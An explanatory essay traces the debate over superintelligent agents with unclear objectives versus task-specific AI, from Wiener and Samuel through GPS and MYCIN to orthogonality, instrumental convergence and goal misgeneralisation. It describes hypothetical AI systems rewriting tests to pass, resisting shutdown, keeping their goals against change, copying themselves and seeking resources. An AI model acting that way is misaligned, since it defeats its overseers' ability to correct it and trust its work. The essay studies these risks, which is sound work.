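# Superintelligent agents with unclear objectives, and the case for putting task-specific AI first

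## The question and its terms

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Some researchers think that a superintelligent system acting on its own towards a goal that differs from what people want could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Others answer that such systems are a long way off, or that nobody has to build them. They argue that AI for particular tasks should come first because it brings benefits sooner or carries less risk.

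Two ways of using AI against disease illustrate the question. The first is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, rates it as more accurate at this task than the most capable scientists. A biologist reads the prediction and decides what to do with it. If the prediction is wrong, a laboratory experiment can reveal the error.

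Someone could give a system a bank account, many computers and an internet connection, and tell it to "find a cure" for cancer. The system could read the literature and propose hypotheses, but it could also rent laboratories, hire people by email and copy its own software onto other machines. Nobody would approve each step, because the system's purpose is to spare people that work.

The NZ Herald recounts an example of how this might go wrong from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which the system works out that the quickest route to a cure is to induce tumours in everyone and run trials on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a blunter example, in which an AI with the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases gets the figure to zero by eliminating all life. Both examples are exaggerated, since no sane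 developer would give so bare an instruction and any current chatbot can explain why killing the patients is not a cure. But they illustrate a real difference between the two systems. An error from AlphaFold has no effect until a person acts on it, while an error in the second system's goal directly affects its actions, and greater skill makes those actions more effective.

### Objectives, tools and agents

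An objective is whatever developers build or train a system to achieve or score well on. In the simplest case, it is a formula. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains this with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. Suppose Mickey writes the spell as a program and defines a score U that is high when the cauldron is full. For each action a that the broom could take, the program estimates the expected score, E[U | a]. It searches through actions for as long as is practical and then takes one with a relatively high estimate, a procedure that doesn't require the broom to have wishes or feelings.

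Developers can seldom score the thing they want, so they score a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for it. If they want working software, the proxy may be the number of tests the program passes. A coding system can then get a perfect score by rewriting the tests so that they always pass, while leaving the software broken. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. AlphaFold's developers also used a proxy. They scored it against protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, but biologists mostly want the shapes that nobody has measured yet.

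An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A tool returns an answer or a design and leaves the action to people. AlphaFold is a tool, while the cure-seeking system and a driverless car are agents. However, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven from computer science alone. It proposes grading each system on four separate scales: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. Separate scales are useful here because people often treat "agent" and "general" as one property, even though a driverless car has a good deal of autonomy and very little generality.

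Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account, it depends on a system's affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. On this view, the same model can be a tool in one setting and part of an agent in another. If someone repeatedly asks a question-answering model what to do next to reach a goal, automatically carries out each answer and feeds the results back in, the whole arrangement is an agent, although the model itself still only answers questions.

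The remaining terms concern breadth. A generalist model is a single model trained to do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that translates, summarises contracts and writes code. It need not match people at any of them. General AI, often called AGI, matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system could replace the bookkeeper, the translator and the software engineer of a firm whose staff all work remotely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns against confusing the two and calls the generalist kind "a much weaker concept". Definitions of general AI differ, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects seven of them.

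*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Chess programs beat every human player by a wide margin, and a superintelligence would have a comparable lead in virology, law, persuasion and nearly everything else. A narrow system can also be superhuman within its own field. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "superhuman" but adds that it is not even competent at anything else.

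### Two ways an objective can be unclear

Developers may write the objective wrongly. Mickey's score included the fullness of the cauldron but not the dryness of the floor, so the workshop flooded. Russell, in a passage that Soares quotes, says that a system optimising over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will often set the other n − k to extreme values. The score doesn't penalise those extremes, so the system will accept them for even a slight gain. If the cure-seeking agent's score counted only patients without tumours, it would omit variables such as money spent, the consent of trial volunteers and the truthfulness of the agent's emails.

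This is a misspecified objective, one that differs from what its designers want. Adding the missing terms one at a time might work for a broom, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that this repair scales, because a complete specification could have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell also expects the usual method of building AI, which he calls the "standard model", to become increasingly untenable in real-world applications because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.

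Training an agent on the correct objective can still give it the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, rewarding it if and only if it got the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favor one goal over the other.

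Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a loss of competence. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, but it trained alongside an expert bot that already did so, and it learned to follow the bot. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. It lost its competence, got stuck near the top of the map, did nothing coherent and scored about zero. In another, they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot to one wrong sphere after another, and the penalties took its score far below zero.

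Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system in a new setting has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition covers only behaviour and does not require the system to have desires or represent a goal internally. This makes it usable in experiments, but also means that the wrong goal may go unnoticed until circumstances change.

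Soares offers human beings as a larger example. Natural selection selected our ancestors for one thing, the spread of their genes, but it produced creatures that care about food, love and beauty, and use contraception. The analogy is imperfect because selection differs from machine training in many ways. Still, selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and the resulting goals did not match what it selected for.

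Many researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment, terms that go back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. "Unclear objective" covers both cases, whether the designers wrote down something other than what they want or training produced a goal that nobody chose and that can't be identified by examining the system. Better wording addresses a badly written objective, but it would not have helped the coin agent, whose reward was already right. That agent needed more varied training, or its developers needed a way to inspect what it had learned. The two faults can also occur together, and Bengio and colleagues argue that either is enough for a capable agent to end up working against people.

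### What "task-specific" can mean

The 2024 interim report describes narrow AI as AI that "is specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". This description is ambiguous because "specialised" can refer to four different facts about a system.

"Task-specific" may refer to training, meaning that developers trained the system on one task. AlphaFold fits this definition, but so does the first and most expensive stage of making a chatbot, in which the model practises only predicting how a text continues. The model learns to translate, program and argue from that one task, so training a system on a narrow task does not guarantee that its abilities will be narrow.

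"Task-specific" may refer to how a model is used. A hospital might use a generalist model only to write discharge letters. The model would still have its other abilities, such as writing code, and someone who hides instructions in a patient's file may be able to use them.

"Narrow" may refer to competence, where a system is good at one task and useless at others, as AlphaGo is. Much of the safety case for narrow AI depends on this sense. Bengio and colleagues think that systems for protein structure, chess or cancer detection are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They caution, however, that narrow agents might collude to make up for one another's gaps.

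"Narrow" may also refer to permitted actions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting its access to files. A generalist model in a sandbox is narrow only in this sense, and it still has some influence because people read its output and act on it. A system with few permitted actions can also do serious harm, as when a driverless car, which can only drive, kills someone.

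| System | Training on one task | One job in use | Competent at one task only | Few permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: it returns a structure |
| Driverless car | Yes, broadly | Yes | Yes | Limited to driving, but on public roads |
| Generalist model that writes discharge letters | First stage only | Yes | No | Depends on what the hospital allows |
| Generalist model in a sandbox, open to any question | First stage only | No | No | Yes |

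A company that assigns one job, such as writing discharge letters, to a generalist model can fairly report the savings as a success for "specialised AI". But the safety argument that applies to AlphaGo does not apply to that model, because the argument rests on what a system is unable to do, and a generalist model can do a great deal. The reverse mistake is also possible, because the 2024 interim report counts a model that performs a wide variety of tasks within structural biology as general-purpose, even though most biologists would call such a system specialised. The terms "task-specific AI" and "narrow AI" are best kept for systems that developers build for one task or one field.

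### Three questions

The disagreement contains three questions, which people often answer in one breath:

1. Is a capable agent with an unclear objective dangerous?
2. Does task-specific AI give more benefit, or less risk, than the alternatives?
3. How near is general AI?

The danger question is what would happen if someone built such an agent. Greater ability does not show whether the agent would be dangerous or safe. As Soares points out, we cannot infer what a system optimises from how well it optimises, or vice versa.

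How near superintelligent agents are is a question of measurement and forecasting. A common measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing measurement efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare robustly with human performance.

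When general AI will arrive and how great a risk it poses are separate questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and that definition does not include the harm's date. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable methods for setting an agent's goals will take twenty years to develop. If general AI is thirty years away, the methods will be ready ten years early. If it is fifteen years away, they will be five years late. The harm from an agent with badly set goals is equally severe in both cases. A later date makes the danger less urgent and gives people time to reduce its probability, if they use it, but does not in itself make the danger smaller. When the date is uncertain, the early end of the range matters more for planning than the middle.

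Usefulness also doesn't establish safety. AlphaFold's accuracy is not evidence about what the cure-seeking agent would do. Narrow systems have hazards too, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws on evidence about them although its subject is general-purpose AI. A malicious user can do harm with a tool that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could design a bioweapon with the non-agentic system they propose. The usefulness of agents may even add to the danger, since it is why companies build them.

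The question about task-specific AI is really two questions, whether specialised systems perform better and whether they are safer. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialisation because they expect it to improve performance. Bengio and colleagues see narrowness as one of several ways to make an AI safer, and the system they most want to build is a broad one that does not act. Either claim could be true without the other. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, takes a third position. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she argues that the promise of a cure is false and serves to justify a dangerous race.

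The right course depends on the combination of answers. If capable agents with unclear objectives are dangerous and general AI is near, then controlling them, or deciding not to build them, is urgent however well task-specific AI performs. If they are dangerous but general AI is far off, a company can reasonably put task-specific products first while researchers work on the problem of objectives. If they are not dangerous, the choice depends mostly on returns, and also on any other risks each kind of system carries. If task-specific AI can deliver most of what people hope to get from general agents, there is less reason to build those agents, no matter when general AI arrives.

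The questions are logically independent, but the same evidence can bear on more than one of them. A generalist model that overtook specialised systems at their own tasks would weaken the case that specialisation is worthwhile and also suggest that general AI is closer.

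## 1950 to 1995: general programs stalled and specialised ones worked

In May 1960 *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limits, which could make them both effective and dangerous.

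Wiener's evidence was a checkers program at IBM that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is a strong claim, since the programmer could still switch the program off, but he could no longer predict its moves.

Wiener also argued that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism can then come too late. An off switch is little help to people who don't know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

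The last part of Wiener's argument concerned machines following their goals literally. He retold the tale of the enchanted broom and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In a 1949 article that The New York Times requested but never printed, he had already predicted that machines would "do what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask", according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

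Wiener's main example was nuclear war. A machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, Wiener thought the machine would probably find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival. Suppose the game awards a point for every enemy missile site destroyed and nothing for cities saved. The best-scoring policy might be to strike first and accept the retaliation. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

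One of Wiener's own examples does not meet his condition about interruption. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles for six months after he should have stopped production. That is enough time for the owner to notice the unsold stock and intervene. The missile example does meet the condition. Later writers argued that a capable agent might itself stop people from intervening, in which case the danger would no longer depend on speed.

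### The checkers program and its author's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the program. Checkers has far too many possible continuations for a computer to follow them all to the end, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, gives a simplified version of the scoring. The program measures features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

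score = w₁ × command + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × pieces

Suppose one move gains a unit of command, while another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. With weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for pieces, the first move scores 9 and the second scores 4 + 8 = 12, so the program plays the second. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the first scores 10 and the second scores 3 + 4 = 7, so it plays the first.

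The program learned by changing its weights. In Wiener's account, it looks back over finished games and favours the weights that go with winning. Samuel's own method could adjust the weights during a game. The program scored a position directly, then scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and treated the second score as more reliable. When the two differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

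In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without saying how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. But as Wiener acknowledged, Samuel was no checkers expert, and with some more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel conceded that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

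Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in an article he called a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central claims. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any "intentions" it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

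Samuel's point about will answers only part of Wiener's essay. Samuel was right to object to Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, because a slave has purposes of his own. But Wiener's war machine can do harm without a will, because it does exactly what its scoring rules reward, and those rules are faulty.

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the learning procedure, but Samuel did not foresee everything the program would learn. Wiener later objected that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions also describes how the war game goes wrong, since the machine would correctly derive a policy of sacrificing the country from a badly chosen definition of victory.

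Samuel allowed for one possible exception, machines of the "neural net" type. He thought their behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous because nobody would know their internal connections. He considered the nets of 1960 far too small to be a threat, but thought practical ones would need a much closer look. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, so his reassurance applies to less of the field than it did when he wrote it.

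The dispute drew attention because computers were spreading quickly. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and would probably reduce technological unemployment. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had a fair case about the preceding twenty years, in which computers had done a great deal of good. But that record is weak evidence about what happens when a fast, capable machine has real power and a bad objective, which would itself be a failing of the person who chose it.

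### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the argument further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

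The word "unquestionably" is doubtful, because improvements may get harder to find. If each generation is 50% better than the one before, the tenth is about 58 times as good as the starting point. But if the first redesign adds 50 points to a score of 100, the next adds 25, the next 12.5 and so on, the total never reaches 200. Good's premises establish that the machine could improve on human designs, but not which of these patterns would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

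I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile reflects a concern he shared with Wiener. A machine that far surpassed people at everything would be hard to correct if its purpose were only an imitation of what they wanted.

### The General Problem Solver

Good's argument depends on a machine with general ability. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had already begun the best-known attempt to build one, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957. They separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem, hoping that one method would work for many problems.

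GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the desired one, picked the most important difference and looked up an action that could reduce it. If something blocked that action, GPS made removing the obstacle a new goal and applied the same procedure to it.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. A small, a medium and a large disc are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to peg C one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Discs can also be placed on peg B along the way.

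1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on A instead of C. The program selects the action "move the large disc to C", but the other two discs are on top of it. Its new goal is to get the medium disc out of the way, onto B.
2. The small disc blocks the medium one, so moving the small disc becomes the next goal. It has to go to C, because B must stay free. The program moves the small disc to C and the medium disc to B.
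3. The program returns to the large disc, but the small disc is now on C and blocks it. The program moves the small disc onto the medium one on B, and then moves the large disc to C.
4. The remaining difference is that the medium disc is on B. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and finally the small disc to C. It has solved the puzzle in seven moves.

The program solves this easily because a person has instructed it to deal with the largest disc first, and that ranking leads straight to the solution. Other puzzles are harder for it. In one old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, two people have to row back to the side they came from, which reduces the number of people across. A program that measures progress by that number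 has to try alternatives until it finds one that works.

Trying every sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical as solutions get longer. With ten possible actions at every step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences and 10²⁰ twenty-step sequences. A computer checking a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check all the twenty-step ones. A good ranking of differences rules out most sequences, but people had to give GPS this ranking, along with the list of actions and the table linking actions to differences. In *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), George Ernst and Newell described how the program handled eleven kinds of task, all small by the standards of real work. Much of its generality came from the people who translated each puzzle into its terms. In his 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill blamed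 the "combinatorial explosion" of possible sequences for many of the field's disappointments.

Simon was more hopeful. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". By 1985, no machine could do all the work of a nurse, a plumber or a manager. In the early 1980s, a critic in The New York Review of Books acknowledged much progress in getting computers to "understand" written words, and even some spoken ones under tightly controlled conditions, but he thought the prospects for machine judgment and understanding, in the usual sense of those words, were very dim.

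Forecasts were more accurate for some kinds of work than for others. Samuel noted in 1981 that computers had handled information far better than Wiener had expected, but automatic factories were late because nobody had understood how much even the most menial factory job depends on vision. Forecasts about a single task could be much more accurate. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected a program to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983.

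### Expert systems and MYCIN

Wiener had already suggested that games suited machines because a learning program needs a clear, objective test of success, such as who won a game of checkers. Most human work has no such test. He compared such work to the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules. One response was to choose a small field in which experts largely agreed on what made a good answer.

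Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford did this with DENDRAL, a program they began in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. They concluded that its performance came mostly from the chemical knowledge built into it and much less from general reasoning. Programs built on this principle became known as expert systems. Their developers interviewed specialists and wrote down the answers as rules.

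MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules and worked backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether a patient's infection came from the bacterium *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions, putting a question to the doctor when it lacked a fact. One rule ran roughly as follows:

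IF the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, and the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two conditions and rates the third at 0.8. MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Another rule, with a strength of 0.6, also points to *Bacteroides* if the organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and grows without oxygen. If the laboratory confirms all three, MYCIN combines the two results as 0.56 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.82. These numbers are not strict probabilities, but each supporting clue raises the score without taking it above 1. MYCIN then chooses drugs to cover the organisms with enough evidence behind them.

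Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each, from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing that any of them came from a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treating doctors 57.5% and the student 30%.

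Each prescriber received 80 judgments, so MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was 52 acceptable ratings to 50. That is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists on these cases, but not that it outperformed them. The judges also rejected about a third of even the top scorer's prescriptions, so the experts agreed less about good treatment than an objective test would require. Still, GPS had never come close to specialist performance on a problem this important. MYCIN never entered routine use, partly because doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions.

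John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained the weakness of such programs in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN contained rules about organisms and drugs, but nothing about what death is or how events unfold over time. This narrowness made its advice dangerous, but the danger was manageable because MYCIN was a tool for doctors, and any doctor who read the advice would know to replace the patient's fluids.

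Companies nevertheless found uses for expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer order, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But engineers had to keep revising its rules as products changed, and those rules were no use in other fields such as medicine. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, in the hope that programs could use it when their specialist rules didn't cover a case. The work went on for decades, which suggests how much common sense MYCIN's developers had been able to leave to the doctor.

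### Nilsson's return to general programs

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on robots in the 1960s, wanted the field to return to its original goal of general competence. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how researchers had moved from general problem-solving to "performance programs", which were highly competent within a limited area. He claimed that the field was beginning to move back towards programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do. In the cholera case, such a program could consult MYCIN about the antibiotic and work out for itself that the patient needed fluids.

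On this view, the success of expert systems did not count against general AI, because a general program would need good tools. But the program would also have to recognise which tool suited a problem and notice when the tool's answer made no sense. GPS and MYCIN had lacked these abilities, and providing them was the hard part, which remained unsolved. Generalist models that call on specialised tools did not arrive until the 2020s.

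Nilsson was still trying to persuade his colleagues ten years after the first essay, which suggests that he had announced the transition too early. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he argued that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs people do for pay. He wanted researchers to build a single educable system that started with extensive abilities and could learn any of thousands of jobs as a person does, rather than a special-purpose system for each job.

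Nilsson also proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This is a harder test than winning at checkers or prescribing for meningitis, and it would have shown at once that Simon's forecast had failed. But it does not settle Nilsson's disagreement with the specialists, because a thousand programs that each did one job would score as well as one program that had learned all thousand.

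## 2000 to 2026: why a capable agent with the wrong goal could be dangerous

Nilsson's proposals were about what a general machine should be able to do. From about 2000, a small group of writers returned to Wiener's worry about what goals such a machine would pursue and whether people could still correct it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known example in 2003. He imagined a superintelligent machine, with the main goal of making paperclips, that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example is deliberately silly, and Bostrom didn't mean it as a forecast. He picked a harmless-sounding goal because a machine doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. The rest of the argument came in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell's *Human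 Compatible* (2019).

### Ability does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding effective ways to reach a goal. Carlsmith's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. Improving a suicide-chess program makes it better at losing but doesn't make it try to win instead.

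The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. As Carlsmith notes, high intelligence could still tend to go with certain goals in practice. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reports a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that human intentions, training material and technical limits all constrain the goals of real systems, so those goals will not be random draws from everything possible. That seems right, and a model that learns from human writing is unlikely to develop the goal of making paperclips. But the thesis only has to block the inference that a very intelligent system must be safe, and it does. Whether training gives a system the right goals is a separate question, and the agent that ran past its coin shows that training can fail to do so.

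### Many goals favour the same means

Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would have reason to want many of the same things, a claim that Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues consider an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. An agent trying to end malaria and one trying to sell shoes could use money too, and all three would achieve more if nobody switched them off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent with a task to finish would have reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't fear death.

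A capable agent also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged. Häggström (2021) explains this with the paperclip machine in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

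Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and offer the machine 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it agrees. The machine would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Still, an agent will not necessarily use every means that would help it. An agent that has to book a flight by this evening gains nothing from buying a data centre, and one that expects people to detect theft has a reason not to steal. According to Bales and colleagues, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the improved version's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed means and found support for only some of them.

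Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes the empirical evidence for such behaviour as limited. He still thinks anyone who gives a system a demanding long-term goal should expect it, because reaching the goal will require certain conditions, such as continued operation. He thinks developers should plan to manage these tendencies rather than count on eliminating them. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with large goals, a lot of time and few restrictions, such as the agent told to cure cancer, and much weaker for one that books flights.

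An agent that sought power might also be able to get it. Bales and colleagues suggest that it could be far more capable than people, or that many cheap copies of it could cooperate. Or people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by putting AI in charge of an army's drones, and this would not require superintelligence.

Carlsmith compares the result with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. An agent that needed resources people were using, or that expected them to shut it down, would have a reason to resist.

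### Would a superintelligent machine see its mistake?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object that the argument shifts between two senses of "intelligence". When its proponents claim that a superintelligent AI would be beyond human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking people care about. When they claim that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. But general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, and an AI much better than people at ethics would surely notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

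Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. Their opponents expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also realise that killing people is bad and that promises matter.

Häggström replies that the Go player could consider all these ideas. Whether it accepts that killing people is bad depends on the standard it uses, and its standard is games won. If someone defined "bad" as breaking the Ten Commandments, it could correctly conclude that killing everyone would be bad, and carry on because following them is not its goal. On this account, the argument requires only instrumental intelligence.

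Häggström acknowledges a gap in this reply. The paperclip machine would give up paperclips if objective moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips. Even a moral machine might not spare us. Bostrom discusses the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

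Bales and colleagues have a simpler answer, which doesn't depend on settling what morality is. They point out that some people in history had general intelligence, threatened large parts of humanity and never reconsidered. Müller and Cannon may be right that some capable systems would improve their goals on reflection, especially since real systems are unlikely to have a single goal as clear as the paperclip machine's. But an agent with muddled goals could also revise them for the worse, so we can't rely on reflection to improve them.

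### Do capable systems need goals at all?

Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that rationality pushes a system towards pursuing goals. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with and less money. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind behaves as if it were maximising some score.

Rohin Shah, who led the paper on goal misgeneralisation, answered in 2018 that this proves too little. Any behaviour maximises some score, even that of a robot that only twitches, because we can always invent a score that rewards exactly those twitches. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that useful systems might be goal-directed in a much weaker sense. A system could plan competently in many situations without trying to reshape the whole world around one goal.

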